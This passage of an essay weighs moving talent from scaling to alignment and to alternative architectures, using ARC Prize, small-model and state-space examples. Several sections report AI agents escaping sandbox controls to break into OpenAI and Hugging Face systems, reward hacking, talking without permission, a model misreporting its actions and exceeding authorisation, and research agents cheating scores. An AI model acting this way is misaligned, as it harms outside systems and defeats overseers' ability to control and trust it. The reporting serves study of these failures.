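One reply is that building capable models sooner leaves less time to make them safe. Suppose that a model good enough for studying some problem will exist in two years, and a model in which the problem is dangerous will exist in six. Alignment researchers then have four years to work with useful models. If more talent goes into scaling and progress is twice as fast, the two models arrive after one year and three years, so researchers can start a year earlier but have only two years to work.

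Alignment would benefit most if useful models arrived quickly and dangerous ones slowly. The need for capable models is therefore a good reason to give alignment researchers access to the best existing models, but not to build the next one as fast as possible. A company that slows down alone may only let a rival build it first. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible.

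This reply fits awkwardly with another of the critics' claims. If one more researcher adds little to scaling, she also does little to shorten the time available, so a critic can't easily hold both that her work is wasted and that it is dangerous. (He could say that it's useless at the margin but that the whole effort is dangerous, in which case persuading individuals to leave won't help much.)

Plenty of alignment research can also use small models. Chen and colleagues studied deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and eight other failures, mostly in openly available models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, which university groups can run.

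### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models at the time. OpenAI never intended to release this model, so the failure occurred in testing rather than in a product.

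OpenAI identifies four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed. One was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, as the boat did when it drove in circles collecting points. The agents also persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated with each other without permission, and adopted goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

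Most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating. But some had read an online description of the test, which indicated that the grader would also check how they had found the answers, so many kept breaking into systems. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra intrusions did not raise their scores.

This weakens the hope that scaling would remove such behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a reinforcement-learning run that had contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on. The training had rewarded some of the cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the test. More compute for reinforcement learning can evidently strengthen bad behaviour if the training tasks reward it. But this was one model with reduced safeguards.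 In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than a hundred.

It is much harder to say whether more alignment researchers would have prevented the incident. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though that version was improved using what OpenAI learned from the incident. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about it or realise how important it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several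 warnings. Hiring more researchers to invent monitors would not have fixed these failures unless somebody also switched the monitors on and passed on the warnings.

Other parts of the problem need research. Developers want a model to keep trying when a task is hard but stop when it is impossible, and to work with other agents without obeying all of them. OpenAI is now building training tasks for both. Reward hacking has been a known problem for at least a decade. It may persist because too few people worked on it or because it is very hard, and the incident supports both explanations equally.

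### A model that OpenAI didn't release

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without asking first.

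Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the same model had also become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and keeping it within its authority. Persistence had also contributed to the Hugging Face incident. If this trade-off is common, people who make agents better at finishing tasks create more work for those trying to keep the agents under control.

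OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it partly credits new training techniques for robustness. But Mint reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack. A company can evidently make a model harder for outsiders to misuse while the model's own unauthorised actions become more frequent. By the rule of thumb from *Safetywashing*, unauthorised action looks like a problem that needs its own researchers.

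Press reports give no figures for how deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra was, so the size of the problem is unclear. Testers found the fault and managers delayed the product because of it, so part of the system worked. With twice as many alignment researchers, OpenAI might have fixed the model in time for October, but it might also have found more reasons to hold it back.

### Moving people to security and alignment

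Companies sometimes reallocate their own staff, and those cases are better evidence than opinion of what reallocation is possible. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of an effort that began in early April. Some researchers also temporarily left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

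The 150 were product engineers, so this wasn't mainly a transfer from scaling. Anthropic gives no number for the researchers who moved. The engineers went to security and related work, which needs skills that many engineers already have. Carlini's doubt about whether he could do good research on misalignment would apply to most of them too. But the episode suggests that a shortage of people in one part of a company can be a matter of priorities, since Anthropic didn't have to wait for universities to train more specialists.

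Some of the most useful alignment work may have come from people usually counted as scaling staff. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice tasks for reinforcement learning faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and asked the people who made the tasks to test and repair them. It flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating.

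To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is unusually direct evidence that alignment work makes a difference, because it compares one model before and after the faulty training. However, training concentrated on 80 faulty sets is much more extreme than any normal training run. Anthropic's checks also didn't prevent three incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

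After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, though it doesn't say how many. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting a big one on 28 August. It says the response caused substantial cost and delay to its research, so the company valued the work these staff had been doing.

Other reports about OpenAI point to a different conclusion, but several are disputed. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. A merger could give safety researchers more influence over how OpenAI trains its models, or make them easier to overrule. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company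 had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

In October three employees who had worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI had fired them on a pretext. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they believe the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly. If they are right, alignment research can lose talented people, or the benefit of their skills, even when nobody chooses to work on scaling instead.

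### Automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues tested a way to do more alignment research without adding people. They built teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and gave each team one of ten alignment failures to reduce in a smaller model.

Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper, and a separate monitor checked the code for rule-breaking. Each agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could read the other agents' results before trying again, and the process lasted up to 48 hours.

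The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would score 0.5. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of three to five test scores, which penalises uneven progress. With two tests, a method that scored 0.8 on one and 0.2 on the other would score 0.4 overall (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2), and a method that produced no improvement on one of them would score 0. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

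For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large.

They then compared the agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to come up with a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Excluding the chip it trains models on, an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150 an hour. On that basis, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person working for eight hours.

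The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could revise their ideas after seeing test results, but the people couldn't. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. A person who saw that result would normally revise the idea and test it again. Researchers at leading companies might also have had better ideas, or at least more time and reason to develop them.

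Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference on average, in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without. But both groups of agents had read the same literature, presumably nearly all of it written by people, and 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on one published technique. The runs therefore show that one more expert's first idea added little to what experts had already published, but not that human ideas no longer matter.

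In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is an encouraging sign that today's models can help align their successors. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

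The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but they warn that an agent that tried harder to cheat could manipulate the tests or tamper with the scoring.

### Where people would still be scarce

All of this depended on good tests to improve against. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues' *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is mainly about work that nobody can easily check. Automated research on such problems could look convincing and still contain serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next model when they hadn't. This could happen even if the research agents were honest.

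Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. If that works, another person who can think of training methods for a familiar problem will add less than she would have in 2022. Someone who can recognise a failure that nobody has measured, or tell when a test is misleading, could add more. A researcher who has spent years running large training jobs may be good at this, since she has seen how models exploit badly designed tasks.

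The agents would be at least partly a product of scaling, because they run on one of the most capable models. But companies can use similar agents to improve capabilities. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment may progress more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some of the harder alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and a research agent that needs days to test one idea can't test 150 in a weekend.

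Anthropic has already faced a shortage of human judgement. Before it rebuilt its system for checking training tasks, automated monitors flagged faulty tasks faster than people could review them. More reviewers would have reduced the backlog, but some reviewers dismissed real faults as false alarms, which left those tasks in training longer than they should have been.

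## What became of the alternatives to scaling

Some able researchers worked on alternatives to scaling during these years, and what became of their ideas is the closest available evidence of what would have happened if more had done so. If an idea came to little, it may have been wrong, large companies may have absorbed it into their own models, or it may never have had enough compute for a fair test. Sara Hooker named a version of this last problem in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, which describes how an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better.

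### A prize for new ideas

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, an annual contest with over a million dollars in prizes for open-source solutions to Chollet's puzzles. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule linking a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Untrained people can solve the puzzles. One of the contest's stated goals is to get more AI researchers to explore new ideas, so it is a direct attempt to do what critics of scaling recommend.

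The ARC Prize attracted 1,430 teams in its first year, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), which also reports that seven start-ups had shifted their priorities to the puzzles and that several large companies had begun work on them internally. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams entered the next year and that the number of papers rose from 47 to 90. Nobody knows how many of these people would otherwise have worked on scaling.

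The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. Entrants' programs had to run on four modest Nvidia chips without internet access, which ruled out the leading commercial models. The winning team, from Nvidia, solved 24% of the puzzles for about 20 cents each. It trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on artificial puzzles, then used test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. This technique is the strongest evidence that the prize has spread a new idea. The organisers first saw two entrants, Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, use it in 2023, and it produced the top scores in 2024 and 2025.

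Commercial language models overtook the contest entries by a wide margin. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* put GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5%.

Chollet and colleagues suspect that some of this gain came from practice on similar puzzles. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, it used the correct number codes for colours in its written reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although their instructions had mentioned neither the contest nor the codes. They can't say how much such practice helped, or whether Google trained the model on such puzzles deliberately.

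Larger pre-training runs don't explain the gain either. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that even the newest language models do poorly on the original, easier puzzles if they can't reason at length before answering. It traces the step-by-step method to DeepMind researchers who built their own procedure around GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and sold it as o1. The ARC Prize Foundation expects other good ideas from outsiders to end up in commercial models the same way. If that usually happens, counting the surviving rivals to language models will understate what independent researchers contributed.

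### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come with no instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the aim. For each completed level the score is

(human actions / model's actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as a fairly typical successful person gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A score near zero can therefore mean that a model finished some levels very inefficiently, but people could solve every game and the best model scored 0.50%.

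| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24.0% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% |

These scores depend partly on the harness, the software that shows the model each frame and controls how much of the past the model can see. The original harness discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense old messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet agreed that such general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use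 them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With OpenAI's features, it also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games. It still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

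This result is strong evidence against the view that language models could not learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores below half a percent for two of the leading models, so performance improved very quickly that summer. The result is weaker evidence about scaling in the narrow sense, because OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to separate the effect of extra compute from that of new methods.

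The contest entrants mostly built on models that scaling had produced. All three winners of a midyear award for ARC-AGI-3 wrap an existing open model from Alibaba or Google, according to ARC Prize. The first-placed team, Tufa Labs, said that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see pictures of the game, and that hand-crafted tools made the model worse. The third-placed entrant wrote extra code for proposing and comparing moves, but turned all of it off in his best run. Both results fit Sutton's argument well. Still, people who can use only four small chips are likely to adapt a model that someone else has already paid to train, whatever the merits of the alternatives.

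### A very small network

One contest paper came closer to what Chollet had hoped for. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and only two layers. DeepSeek's R1, one of the language models she compares it with, has almost 100,000 times as many parameters.

Instead of passing a puzzle through many different layers, the model uses the same two again and again:

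1. It starts with the puzzle, a provisional answer, and a set of numbers that serves as a scratchpad.
2. It updates the scratchpad six times, looking at the puzzle, the current answer and the scratchpad itself.
3. It uses the scratchpad to revise the answer.
4. It goes through this cycle three times to complete one improvement step, and takes up to 16 such steps.

One improvement step is equivalent to 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 layers, so all 16 steps are equivalent to 672 layers. During training, the model receives a correction after each step and learns to turn a poor answer into a better one.

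It solved 44.6% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Training it took about three days on four leading chips, or 288 chip-hours, which would cost under $900 at $3 per chip-hour. On the same two sets, R1 solved 15.8% and 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37.0% and 4.9%. The best language model in the comparison, Grok 4, solved 66.7% and 16.0%.

The comparison favors the small model in one respect, because it trained only on puzzles of the kind it would face, with a thousand altered copies of each. It can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email, whereas the language models had learned to do a vast number of things.

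It's also unclear whether more compute would have let the model compete with large ones. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers and halved the scratchpad updates to keep the total work similar, accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She thinks the larger network memorised its few training examples. More repetitions might have helped with harder problems, but she lacked the resources to try, and some settings ran out of memory. So the model has had a fair test as a puzzle-solver that needs little compute, but not as the basis of a general system.

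Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists more than half a dozen related designs, including one that addresses an important limitation of the original, which could give only one answer to each question. Cognizant, an IT company, took a different approach to building a small solver. Its *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a Transformer with 75 million parameters, designed for coloured grids, that took a little over four hours on one chip to train and produce its answers. It solved about 17% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and all these figures are the company's own.

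*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 winner's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This is modest support for Marcus's preferred mixture of neural networks and explicit rules. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, so a user who cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose this approach. It might suit someone who needs to inspect the reasoning, or who has millions of similar puzzles and little money.

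### Mathematics with a proof checker

Mathematics is a better test of such mixtures because a rich company backed them, so any failure would be hard to blame on a lack of compute. In January 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry, which paired a language model with a program that applied the rules of geometry to deduce everything that followed from the facts in a problem. If the program got stuck, the language model suggested an extra point or line to draw, and the deduction began again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past Olympiads, the leading contests for school pupils, compared with 10 for the previous best program.

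AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced that July, covered other kinds of mathematics. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and used reinforcement learning to improve from the proofs that passed. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in all.

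A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of the six new problems, enough for a gold medal. The models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit. Chollet and colleagues treat this result, along with the gains on ARC-AGI-2, as a success for AI reasoning systems in general.

The formal approach still worked, though. Harmonic, a start-up, also solved five of the 2025 problems with a system that searched for proofs in Lean. General models had caught up without needing to search for formal proofs, partly by learning from the earlier work. DeepMind said it had trained its gold-medal model with methods that could use theorem-proving data. AlphaProof had started from a language model, so the two lines of research were never completely separate.

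The contest score doesn't measure a formal system's main advantage for robustness, which is that its proofs are easier to check. An expert may spend days looking for a mistake in a long proof written in English. If Lean accepts a proof, she only has to check that the formal statement means what it should. This advantage remains even if a language model finds the proof, which is a reason to keep people working on formal methods after those methods have lost their lead in contests.

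### Replacing some of the Transformer

State-space models began as a direct alternative to the Transformer, and much of the early work on them came from Stanford University. A Transformer's attention layers compare each token with every earlier one, so a passage ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, and the model must keep information about every token in memory. A state-space layer instead keeps a summary of fixed size, h, and updates it as each token x arrives:

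h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

A_t controls how much of the old summary to keep, B_t what to add from the new token, and C_t what to read out as the result, y. Ten times as much text takes only ten times as much work. Linear attention also replaces the growing record of past tokens with a running summary. Unlike an LSTM, which must process its training text in order, these designs let a chip process many training tokens at once.

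The fixed summary is also the weakness. A model that reads a telephone directory this way has to store every number before the user asks for one, and a small summary can't hold them all, whereas a Transformer can look back at the right line after the user asks.

Hooker's hardware lottery is easy to see here. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, in which the current token affects what the model keeps in memory. They had to write special code to make it run fast on graphics chips. For Mamba-2, a year later, they fitted the design to the chips by restricting the form of A_t so that most of the work was multiplying large matrices, which the chips do extremely quickly. Dao also wrote FlashAttention, a faster way to compute ordinary attention that made Transformers cheaper to scale, so it is hard to say whether his talent went to scaling or to its alternatives.

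This alternative got a reasonably fair test. In 2024 a team at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, giving each design the same data. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the Transformer on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying from the text or learning from examples in it. A hybrid in which about 7% of the layers used attention beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

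Several companies have since released hybrids. AI21's Jamba uses one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, IBM's Granite 4.0 family includes models with one for every nine Mamba-2 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has one for every three layers of linear attention. But the Chinese company MiniMax, which had built large models mostly from linear attention, returned to full attention in 2025 for its M2 model. It said that linear attention's weaknesses on complicated reasoning had become clear at larger scale, and that the supporting software was less mature. More engineers might be able to improve the software but may not be able to fix the weaknesses in reasoning.

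State-space models did not replace the Transformer, but companies adopted their memory-saving layers and kept some attention to make up for the weakness of those layers. People working outside the main line of scaling produced something useful, and much of its value lies in making larger models and longer inputs practical.

### Companies built on other ideas

LeCun and Sutskever can afford experiments that a university can't. LeCun's approach trains a network to predict an abstract description of the missing part of a video from the rest. Because the network doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details like the exact movement of leaves. In 2025, while he was still at Meta, he and his colleagues released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects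 in laboratories it had not seen before.

V-JEPA 2 is itself a Transformer, with up to about a billion parameters, and it improved with more video and a larger network. LeCun is therefore proposing to change what models learn from and predict, and still expects scale to help. The robot results show that the method works on simple physical tasks, but not that it will lead to human-level intelligence sooner than language models would. His well-funded company, AMI Labs, is only about a year old, which is too soon to judge its basic research.

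Even less is public about Sutskever's SSI. It had released no model and published no research when he spoke to Patel in November 2025, more than a year after he founded it. The $3 billion it had raised by then reflects investors' confidence in Sutskever and isn't a research result. Without published research, outsiders can't tell whether SSI's idea is failing or going well, and other researchers can't build on its work. The models that ARC Prize tested between June and late November 2026 include none from SSI or AMI Labs, although a system that learns from video might not suit those puzzles anyway.

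Inception, a smaller company, does have an entry. Its Mercury models use a method called diffusion, drafting a whole passage and then revising it several times, whereas ordinary language models write one token after another. In October 2026 Mercury 3 Preview scored 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the foundation tested the same month, scored 91.3% and 97.46%. The companies are unlikely to have spent similar amounts on training, so the gap doesn't show that diffusion is a worse method. Inception also sells its models mainly on speed, which these scores don't measure. Some evidence for diffusion comes from the 2025 contest, where the second-placed team improved substantially after switching from an ordinary language model to a diffusion model, though it also changed other parts of its system.

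### Ideas that left little trace

All these ideas lasted long enough for someone to write about them. Abandoned ones are much harder to find, so the cases above can't show how often a researcher who leaves scaling produces anything useful. The few recorded failures tend to appear in accounts of successes. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists five changes that didn't help her model, to save others from trying them. Cognizant's researchers set out to build a program to guide an evolutionary search. It worked less well than they hoped, but they noticed that a supporting part of the system was better at the puzzles.

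The bias can also run the other way. If someone invented a good architecture but abandoned it after a few small tests, nobody would now know to count it as a loss. Large companies test many more ideas, and at larger scales, but have little reason to publish the ones that fail.

The ARC Prize keeps a better record of results than most, because it scores every entry, including the bad ones. Teams made 15,154 submissions in 2025. The organisers also award prizes for papers with new ideas, even if their scores are low. A paper on a model that solved 8% of the harder puzzles won $50,000 this way. But most teams never write a paper, and a low score alone doesn't show whether the idea was wrong or the entrant ran out of time.
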